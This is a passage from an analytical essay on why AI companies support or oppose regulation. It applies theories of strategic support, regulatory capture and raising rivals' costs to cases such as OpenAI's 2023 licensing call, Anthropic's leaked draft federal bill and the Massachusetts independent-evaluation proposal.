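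Researchers also have far less access to AI companies' private discussions than Broockman had to the NAM's. They can still compare what a company tells legislators with what it tells investors, and check whether it pays for a trade association that is fighting the same bill. This evidence is weaker than internal minutes, partly because every audience can read the company's public statements.

### Three predictions for AI bills

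A simple calculation shows when strategic support makes sense. Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million, and that by supporting it the company could win amendments worth $15 million. Its endorsement would also make the bill ten percentage points more likely to pass. To keep the example simple, assume that opposing the bill would achieve nothing. The company should support it if

(q + 0.10) × $85 million < q × $100 million

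where q is the bill's chance of passing without the company's support. This is true when q is above about 57%.

| Chance of passing without the company's support | Expected cost of opposing | Expected cost of supporting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30 million | $34 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $59.5 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $85 million |

A company would withhold its endorsement for longer if opposition could reduce the bill's chances. If the bill were certain to pass, even a trivial amendment would justify endorsing it, because the endorsement could not make passage any more likely.

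If companies support laws because they expect them to pass anyway, their support should rise with a bill's chance of passing. They would tend to endorse AI bills late, for example after a decisive vote or a signal that the governor will sign. A company that endorses a bill when it looks unlikely to pass is more likely to want the bill or to have another reason for supporting it, such as pressure from investors.

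Strategic support should also fade if the threat of a law recedes. After a veto or a change of government, a strategic supporter has no reason to keep campaigning for the law and may oppose the next version, while a sincere supporter should keep asking for it. Pressure from investors can sustain strategic support, however, as it may have done in the methane case. A public reversal can be embarrassing, so researchers should also look for quieter signs, such as a company that stops mentioning a bill it once endorsed.

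The third prediction is that companies will support the weakest version that can pass, and will switch to a weaker one if it becomes viable. The House and Senate texts of KOSA offer a possible test. A company that supports the bill strategically but objects to the Senate's duty of care should prefer the House version as long as that version has a realistic chance of passing.

"Weakest" here means the least burdensome to the company, which may not be the version that does the least. Byrnes's plan covered more kinds of care than the administration's, but it was voluntary and kept the programme out of Social Security. A frontier developer might likewise accept many reporting requirements in exchange for removing one provision that could delay a new model. Researchers therefore need to find out which provisions a company objects to before they rank the versions of a bill.

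A company practising preemptive accommodation may give a similar endorsement, but earlier and for a different purpose. Medicare's opponents tried both strategies. They backed Kerr-Mills in 1960 to weaken demand for a larger programme before its supporters had the votes. By 1965 the supporters had the votes, and the business groups backed Byrnes's plan to change what Congress would pass. If AI companies are practising preemptive accommodation, we would expect them to propose mild rules while stricter bills are still short of votes. If they are only making the best of laws they can't stop, we would expect them to wait until those bills have majorities.

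## Regulatory capture: rules written for the industry or weakened by it

The theories so far explain why a company takes a position, but not whether the resulting law is good for the public. People who allege regulatory capture do judge the law, because they claim that an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. When they accuse AI companies of capture, they may mean either that the companies want regulation because it limits competition, or that the companies are weakening regulation because it costs them money.

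### Regulation as something an industry buys

The first version comes from the economist George Stigler (1971), who treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries demand. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and ...". Carrigan and Coglianese explain his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Only the state can force people to pay taxes and follow rules. It can use that power to help an industry in four main ways: by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, restricting substitute products or promoting complementary ones, and fixing prices. Stigler thought companies usually prefer keeping out new competitors to receiving subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy.

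Stigler's second premise, like Wilson's, is that people mostly organise only when they have a lot at stake. Companies in a regulated industry have a lot at stake, unlike most consumers, and they can offer politicians campaign money, jobs for party members and help in getting out the vote. Stigler therefore thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, for serving the railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

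Stigler's evidence was thin. He studied the limits that American states set on the size and weight of trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where trucks mattered more to farming, and stricter where railway hauls were short and trucks competed more directly with trains. He also found that states tended to license larger occupations earlier, though he called those results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out that both patterns could have arisen if states were serving the public. States with long railway hauls are typically thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. States may have licensed the largest occupations first because more customers needed protection from bad practitioners.

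In 1976 another economist, Sam Peltzman, made the theory more realistic by giving consumers some influence too. In his model, a regulator who sets an industry's price gains support from the industry when profits rise and loses support from consumers when the price rises. The regulator keeps raising the price until another small increase would lose as much support as it gained. This point is always below the price a monopoly would choose. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a slightly lower price barely reduces profit but still gains support from consumers.

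For example, suppose each unit costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would push the price down to $20, while a monopoly would charge $60 and make a profit of $1,600. A regulator who values a dollar of profit three times as much as a dollar of benefit to consumers would set the price at $52. Compared with the monopoly price, this lowers the industry's profit by $64 and makes consumers $352 better off.

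Peltzman's version is harder to refute than Stigler's because an AI bill can benefit developers overall even if it contains duties they dislike. Their complaints about particular provisions therefore don't disprove the theory. But the idea that industries generally get the regulation they want fits poorly with history. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the rules that had limited competition in airlines and trucking. Companies had also failed to stop many environmental and consumer protection laws in the preceding years.

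### Regulation that the industry weakens

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the second version corrosive capture. The public wants a rule that would cost the industry money, and the industry makes the rule weaker than it should be, either while legislators are writing the law or later, when an agency applies and enforces it.

In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how an industry could capture its regulator after a law passes. Melnick summarises Bernstein's argument in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*. A scandal or disaster angers the public, and legislators create a regulator in response. The public then loses interest, but the companies continue to deal with the regulator every week, and the regulator gradually comes to prefer good relations with them to conflict.

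Bernstein thought capture was inevitable, but Melnick cites several studies showing that the US Environmental Protection Agency remained an adversary of the companies it regulated. The reformers who designed its laws knew about capture and tried to prevent it with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue.

Stigler's version and corrosive capture share a premise, which is that companies are better organised than the public. They differ over whether regulation is worth having. Let R be what a company gains because a rule reduces competition, and C what it pays to comply. If R is greater than C, the company should want the rule. If C is greater than R, it should try to defeat or weaken it. The two versions therefore predict opposite positions on frontier rules:

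| | Stigler's version (R > C) | Corrosive capture (C > R) |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a new frontier rule | Support | Oppose, or support once it is weaker |
| Amendments the company seeks | Tougher conditions for entering the market | Fewer duties and weaker enforcement |
| Position on repeal | Oppose | Support |
| Remedy | Remove the rule | Strengthen the rule, or shield the regulator from the industry |

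Confusing the two kinds of capture can do harm, because deregulation removes an entry barrier under Stigler's version but gives the industry what it wants under corrosive capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) starts from Stigler's version and argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. It concludes that lawmakers should rarely write special laws for new technology and rely instead on general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence. Someone worried about corrosive capture could agree that these companies are likely to shape the rules and still draw the opposite conclusion.

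The positions companies took in 2024 and 2025 fit Stigler's version badly. An industry that wanted frontier rules as protection from competition should have welcomed SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI also opposed SB 53. It later supported SB 315, but that is weak evidence for Stigler's version because the law covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to keep out startups. The law could still burden some of the covered companies more than others.

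The theory of corrosive capture correctly predicts that companies would oppose these bills, but so does the simpler explanation that the bills would have cost them money. A company that argues openly against a bill is not engaging in capture, even if it wins. Calling the result "capture" implies that the public lost because of it, which needs separate evidence.

### What it takes to prove capture

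Carpenter and Moss complain that people see capture behind almost every failure of regulation and seldom check. They compare this to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two arguing a few days earlier. They want anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. There is a defensible account of what the public interest requires.
2. Policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
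3. The industry acted to bring about this shift, and its actions caused it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". For generations, his letter has been one of the documents scholars quote most often as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railways. Establishing whether the commission did so would require studying its decisions.

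Evidence that a group benefited from a rule does not show that the group was responsible for it either, as Melnick argues. American producers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, endorsed the international treaty against CFCs once they saw that they could make windfall profits from it. But Melnick notes that the producers were slow to support the treaty and that Congress eventually taxed the profits away.

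The first requirement is the hardest to meet, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests looking for it in laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if challenged, the courts have upheld. Capture then means that an industry has moved policy away from the purpose of those laws. This test works well for an agency applying an established law, but much less well for AI bills, because a bill that legislators are still negotiating has no settled purpose. Using its first draft as the benchmark would assume that the draft was right, but the early text of AB 3211 required a "maximally indelible" watermark that may not have been achievable.

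New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding". According to the review, they admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which regulated American airlines, comes closest. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The definition is still useful because it helps identify which part of an accusation lacks evidence.

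Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a rule less useful than it could have been, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the rule does more harm than good. They think most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. A rule that companies influenced may therefore still be worth keeping. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly argues that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

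### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared no regulation or weak regulation, both of which would be corrosive capture, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

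The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (influence over what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (deference to prestigious companies) | 7 |
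| Media capture | 7 |

Interviews are a good way to find out how companies might exert influence, especially in private meetings, because the experts may know about conversations that left no public record. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, but that figure doesn't measure how often it changed a law. Seventeen people are also too few to support fine comparisons between channels. If most of them had read the same articles or worked in the same circles, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

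In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture described in earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles appeared around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, and the most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

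This study covers more countries and kinds of behaviour than the interviews, and other researchers can reuse its categories. Its main weakness as evidence of capture is that it counts attempts, not results. It includes a company's claim that a rule would stifle innovation even if the claim is true or no official believed it. It also counts breaches of copyright law, which are serious but aren't the same as steering regulation. The 249 cases come from 100 articles about four prominent events, so they can't show how common these practices are in ordinary lawmaking. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* acknowledges that the researchers cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

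By Carpenter and Moss's standard, both studies mainly provide evidence that companies try to influence policy, which is the first half of the third requirement. A study of the second requirement and of causation could follow a bill such as SB 1047 from draft to draft, match each change to the letters legislators had received, and ask the bill's staff why each change was made. It would also have to argue whether each change made the bill better or worse for the public, since companies sometimes point out real mistakes.

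Companies may also use safety work to influence regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge that makes this charge in its title, *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. The charge reverses the usual reading of a company's safety work as a sign that it would accept regulation. A company might, for instance, point to its own safety tests as a reason for the government not to run any. It might also propose its own methods as the legal standard, so that the law requires only what it already does. Either would be a form of corrosive capture if the government's tests would have been better. But the same tests could also make a company more willing to accept a law by lowering its cost of complying. The important difference is whether the company offers its safety work in place of outside oversight or for use in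 it.

### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. He also said new rules should not stop small companies and open-source projects from innovating.

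This looks like a textbook case of Stigler's theory. Licensing was one of his two examples, and OpenAI was the best-known company in a market that many others were trying to enter. Requiring official permission to release a model creates a barrier that OpenAI, with its lawyers and safety staff, could overcome more easily than most developers.

The case for capture is much weaker when judged by the three requirements. One can defend licences for technology that might cause a catastrophe as serving the public interest, just as one can defend them for new medicines. The exemption for smaller developers would also have lowered the barrier to entry, depending on where Congress drew the line. The second requirement fails because policy did not shift, so OpenAI cannot have caused a shift. Congress never created the agency, and none of SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315 requires a licence.

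OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also casts doubt on the motive. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to lighten its duties under the AI Act. These actions fit corrosive capture better than Stigler's version.

Altman may have asked for licences because he believed they were necessary, and later changed his mind, or he may have wanted them only from a federal agency. The proposal may also have carried little risk for him, because Congress seemed unlikely to act on it. Like Olney's letter, his testimony is evidence only of what one person said he wanted, although people quote it as proof of what happened to policy.

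### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft bill is more informative because it put the company's requests into legal language. Politico published the 37-page text on October 16, 2026. The text never names Anthropic and has no sponsor or bill number, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then confirmed that it came from the company, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published policy framework as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices.

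The draft covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and the Commerce Department would be the regulator.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only in narrow circumstances. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

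Even then, the Commerce Department could not block the model on its own. It would have to make its case to a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model, and the bill would displace some state laws on frontier AI.

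The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If evaluators found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had reason to know about this danger, because its co-founder Jack Clark wrote *Regulatory Markets* (2023) with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper warned that private regulators selling their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. It argued that the government would therefore need well-funded oversight of the private regulators.

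Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the court procedure. The judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder than it already was to get a court order against a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, criticised the bill for providing no way to update the rules, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

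Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which does set standards for evaluators. But he found it better in some respects, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

Cimino conceded some of this. He said the company would revise the language on state laws, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said the risk thresholds came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the court's role more firmly, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

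The comparison with workplace dangers does not help Anthropic much. Mowshowitz points out that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He argues that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down before arguing about it.

The draft's contents mostly fit corrosive capture, even though a company wrote a rule for its own industry, as in Stigler's version. The provisions that drew the most criticism make enforcement harder and oversight less demanding. The low computing threshold is a partial exception, because it would bring more developers under the law.

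How far the draft departs from the public interest depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the FRONTIER Act, the draft falls short on evaluators and on blocking, and a law based on it would be a case of weak capture. If Calvin is right that such a law would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, it could be a case of strong capture. That also depends on how much safety the new evaluations and incident reports would add, which nobody can measure from the text. But some limits on government power also serve the public, which has an interest in preventing officials from shutting down a company's product to punish it. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

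The other two requirements are easier to judge. Anthropic clearly acted to influence policy, but the leaked draft had not changed any law, so it was an attempt at influence and not yet capture. The attempt also became less likely to succeed once people could read the draft. Anthropic had circulated the text in confidence, and promised changes within days of its publication. This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best when few people are paying attention.

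If Congress passes a frontier AI law, Anthropic's draft will make it easier to test for the company's influence. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would be poor evidence, because legislators could have copied them from California. A rule that courts must decide "without deference" to the regulator would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the bill's sponsors had not proposed such a rule before receiving the draft.

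## Rules that cost competitors more

Stigler's theory implies that a company can profit from a rule that binds it if the rule weakens its competitors enough. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when it is profitable.

In their model, one dominant company competes with many small ones. A rule such as a mandatory product standard makes each unit more expensive to produce, so the small companies produce less. The dominant company can then raise its price or take over some of their customers. It gains if the price it could charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. The gain is larger when customers keep buying despite higher prices.

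Salop and Scheffman compare raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. A company that does this loses money first and may never get it back. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every competitor survives, and it may be cheap. For example, a product standard could exclude competitors and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

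### An example with two companies

Suppose a large company and a small one sell the same product. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit they sell between them. A unit costs the large company $10 to make and the small one $40. If each chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, the large company sells 40 units and the small one 10, at $50 per unit. The table shows how different rules would change their profits.

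| Rule | Price | Large company's profit | Small company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $1,600 | $100 |
| Fixed cost of $80 for each company | $50 | $1,520 | $20 |
| Fixed cost of $150 for each company | $55 | $1,875 | Closes |
| $6 per unit for both | $54 | $1,444 | $64 |
| $30 per unit for both | $70 | $900 | Closes |
| $3 per unit for the large company, $9 for the small one | $54 | $1,681 | $25 |

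A fixed cost of $80 reduces each company's profit by $80. A fixed cost of $150 is more than the small company earns, so it closes. The large company then raises its price and makes $275 more than it did without the rule. Any fixed cost between $100 and $425 would also close the small company and leave the large one better off. Above $425, the large company would pay more to comply than it would gain from its competitor's exit.

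The advantage disappears when the rule adds the same cost to every unit. If the large company kept selling 40 units, each extra dollar of cost per unit for its competitor would raise the price by only 50 cents, while the large company's own cost per unit would rise by the full dollar. Even a charge of $30 per unit, which forces the small company to close, leaves the large one much worse off.

A cost per unit can still help the large company if it is higher for the competitor. In this example, the large company gains when its own extra cost per unit is less than half its competitor's, as in the last row.

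Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory is about costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't change what a company charges or produces while it stays in business, so it helps competitors only if it makes the company close or keeps new companies out of the market. This matters for AI laws because the cost of an audit is mostly fixed.

### Philip Morris and 20,000 lobbying reports

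In 2009 the US Congress debated whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, the dominant cigarette maker, which makes Marlboro, was the bill's most vocal supporter. Smaller makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it hardest, as the economists Macedoni and Weinberger recount in an article for ProMarket. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law required testing and reporting that Philip Morris could afford more easily than its competitors.

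The law also restricted advertising, which may have helped Philip Morris by making it harder for competitors to win over Marlboro smokers, even if complying with the law cost them little. Philip Morris's support is therefore good evidence that a dominant company can want regulation, but weaker evidence that compliance costs were the reason.

Macedoni and Weinberger's *Lobbying for Regulations* (2024), the research behind the article, extends the example above to a market with many companies. A rule that raises fixed costs drives out the least productive companies, and their customers move to the survivors. The most productive survivors gain more from these customers than they pay to comply, so they have a reason to lobby for the rule. If the rule raises only the cost per unit, by the same proportion for every company, none of them has a reason to lobby for it.

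To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger needed to know which companies had supported strict rules. American companies must report what they lobby on, but not which side they take. Searching the reports for words such as "support" does not solve the problem. One company, for example, reported supporting a congressional resolution that would have overturned an environmental finding, so it was opposing regulation.

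For the 2024 version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger read 3,086 reports and found 1,434 that supported stricter regulation and 387 that opposed it. Most of the others did not reveal a clear position. They used these reports to train software that classified a much larger set from publicly listed companies. The 2026 version is based on more than 20,000 reports.

In their ProMarket article, Macedoni and Weinberger report that larger companies were more likely to support strict rules. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and those where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Companies with heavy debts or equipment that is hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation, because adapting would cost them more.

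They also tested three other reasons why large companies might support regulation: to influence what a rule says, to advertise the quality of their products, or to improve their reputations. The relationship with size remained after they accounted for these reasons using data on lobbying spending, research spending, and environmental and social ratings. They did not test preemptive accommodation, though large companies are obvious targets for regulators and so may have more reason to accept a mild rule early.

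The 12-point figure is uncertain because the size of the effect depends on the method. In the main analysis of the 2024 version, a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support strict rules. The later analysis uses a different set of reports and compares companies with similar amounts of capital, which may explain much of the change. The software in the earlier version also classified about 97% of the reports with a known position as supportive, compared with 79% of those the researchers read themselves. Some of that gap may reflect the topics they chose to read about, but the software may also have missed opposition.

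Companies also choose what to write in these reports, so one that opposes a popular rule can describe its lobbying vaguely or leave it to its trade association. The study is therefore better evidence that size affects companies' positions than that most companies welcome regulation. It also provides little evidence about startups, because even a small listed company is much larger than most of them.

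### When competitors would find it harder to adapt

*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) studies rules that raise companies' unit costs by different amounts. In its two-company model, regulation increases one company's profit only if its cost of adjusting is less than half its competitor's, the same condition as in the last row of the table. At most one company can gain, and if the costs are closer together, both lose.

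A rule can cost one company much more than its competitor. In 2009 the aluminium producer Alcoa supported a bill to create a national market in carbon permits, although making aluminium takes a great deal of energy. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter, which got its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

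A company may also discover its advantage only after a rule takes effect. The energy company Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule burdened competitors with older gas plants far more than it burdened Xcel, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one. OpenAI's move from opposing SB 53 to endorsing SB 315 could have a similar explanation, but only if OpenAI found SB 53 easier to comply with than its competitors did, and nobody has published the figures needed to check that.

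More broadly, Kennard found that companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the 2009 climate bill when their competitors were expected to face high costs, based on where those competitors operated. This tests the theory more directly than a correlation with company size, because it measures the competitors' burden and not just the supporter's ability to pay.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

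A company that wants to burden its competitors can't easily say so in public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how it can benefit from allies with better arguments. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to work together, and politicians could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' reasons.

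People have applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI policy, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The comparison can explain how a bill gets enough support to pass, but not why any particular company supports it. A company that fears catastrophe would join the same coalition as one that wants to slow its competitors. A company may also have both motives, whereas Yandle's two groups each had only one.

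One way to tell whether a company supports a law out of self-interest, like a bootlegger, or on principle, like a Baptist, is to look at what it asks for when its interests conflict with the campaigners' goals. A bootlegger should care most about provisions that hurt its competitors. If the campaigners find a way to achieve the same goal without those provisions, a bootlegger should lose interest, while a Baptist should accept the change.

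### What revenue thresholds change

Legislators have largely exempted startups from frontier rules, though many critics worry that large developers want these rules because startups couldn't afford to comply. SB 315 applies only above a $500 million revenue threshold, which excludes startups, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the same line. An earlier Massachusetts bill also used that threshold, according to BillTrack50. Coverage under the federal FRONTIER Act depends instead on how much a company invests in AI research and development. Representative Franklin, who backs the bill, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that this would spare startups and smaller innovators.

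The exemptions are partial, since SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Even so, a revenue threshold mostly reverses the advantage in the two-company example, because only the large company pays the fixed cost. A company that supported frontier rules to hold back startups should therefore oppose the threshold or try to lower it.

The evidence that AI companies support rules that cost their competitors more is mixed. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have spared smaller developers. The low computing threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill fits the theory better, but whether the bill would cover any small companies depends on how much revenue the developer of a model above that threshold is likely to have.

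The fixed costs would also be unlikely to force out any company that the state laws do cover. In the earlier illustrative figures, a mild frontier rule cost $5 million a year, which would be at most 1% of revenue for a company above the threshold. So if large developers use these rules against each other, it must be through unequal costs, such as a review that delays one company's models more than another's. A company might also use a rule to burden suppliers or distributors instead of direct competitors.

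### The split over Massachusetts

In 2026 three large developers took different sides on a rule that would cover all of them. In July the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI provisions to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that leading developers would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop development.

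Illinois's yearly audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures. Massachusetts would require a similar yearly audit, plus more frequent reviews that judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines.

Anthropic called a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluations of AI models "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers feared. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. In letters on August 18 and 19, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent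 model evaluations* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google also opposed the bill.

The split counts against the simple version of the theory, in which the biggest company wants the rule because it can best bear a fixed cost. Google's parent, Alphabet, is by far the largest of the three and could most easily afford three or four reviews a year. If size decided the matter, as Macedoni and Weinberger's results suggest it often does, Google should have been the supporter.

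Kennard's version could still be right. Anthropic might gain if the reviews cost it much less than they cost OpenAI and Google, perhaps because it already arranges similar tests or releases fewer models that need review. The largest difference would probably come from delays, since holding back a model for a few weeks can cost far more than the review itself. But a developer's willingness to undergo reviews is not evidence that reviews would delay its models less than its competitors' models.

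The bill's wording makes it unclear how long the delays would be. *Senate No. 3224*, the Massachusetts Senate's text of one version of the proposal, requires a developer to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing a risk report, but that provision doesn't require the evaluator's approval before a release. Reviews could still slow a developer down by taking up its safety staff's time or by finding a problem that the developer feels obliged to fix. If the delays were short for everyone, OpenAI would have less reason to object, and Anthropic would gain little from its competitors' delays.

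Anthropic's later conduct also fits the theory poorly. Its draft federal bill called for outside assessments every 180 days, less often than the Massachusetts proposal. A company that wanted frequent reviews mainly to slow its competitors should have asked for them at least as often nationwide, where they would slow competitors just as much. But Anthropic may have thought Congress would accept only a milder rule.

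Anthropic's position in Massachusetts can also be explained without any advantage over competitors. The company had already supported SB 53 and SB 315, so its position was consistent with a real preference for more oversight. It also markets itself to customers as a company that takes safety seriously, and praising a strict bill helps maintain that reputation. Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers considered the rules. The donations suggest that some employees cared about the state's politics, but they could have given because they feared AI or because they wanted to help their employer.

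The proposal's poor prospects make the reputational explanation more plausible, because a company risks little by endorsing a strict rule that may never take effect. The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill, by 148 votes to 2, without the AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers still had not agreed on a text in early December, and that the bill would die if they failed to finish by January 5. With passage this uncertain, Anthropic was probably not just making the best of a law it considered inevitable.

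Better evidence would be how much each company spends on outside evaluations and how long those evaluations delay its releases. If Anthropic's costs were similar to its competitors', it would lose from the rule under Kennard's model, and its support would need another explanation.

### Age checks in app stores

A company can also support a rule that falls on businesses elsewhere in its supply chain. Meta, for example, supports laws that make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's permission before a child downloads an app. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later. The main burden falls on Apple and Google, which run the two dominant app stores for phones and objected to both bills.

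The theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't seem to explain this, even though Google competes with Meta for advertising. The theory requires Meta to gain sales or charge higher prices because its competitors' costs rise, and it is hard to see how that would happen. Advertisers wouldn't move their budgets from Google to Meta just because Google's app store started checking ages. Meta would gain even less from raising Apple's costs, since Apple earns most of its money from devices.

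Meta has a more direct reason to support these laws. They would make app stores do work that legislators might otherwise demand of Meta. Many proposals would make each social media company check ages itself, and Meta owns several of the largest services. Cost incidence explains its position better than a wish to weaken Apple and Google, because Meta could benefit even if the laws cost the app stores nothing.

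One can also reasonably argue that the app store is the best place to check ages. Parents could prove a child's age once instead of separately for every app, and fewer companies would need to handle their documents. Meta could also lose users under these laws, because some parents will refuse to let their children download Instagram.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour if a legislature proposes duties for both app stores and social media companies. A social media company that wants to raise its rivals' costs might accept duties of its own if the app stores' duties were much heavier, while one that mainly wants to avoid the work should support app-store checks only if they replace its own. Meta's resistance to KOSA, which would have imposed duties on its platforms, fits the second motive better, although KOSA went far beyond age checks.

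SB 1047 gave AI developers no similar chance to shift the burden to their suppliers of computing power, because it placed duties on both.

### Whether the costs reach startups indirectly

Engine, an advocacy group for startups, argues that revenue thresholds do not fully protect its members. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) warns that frontier rules written for the largest models still affect the startups that build products on them. Engine does not estimate the cost to those startups.

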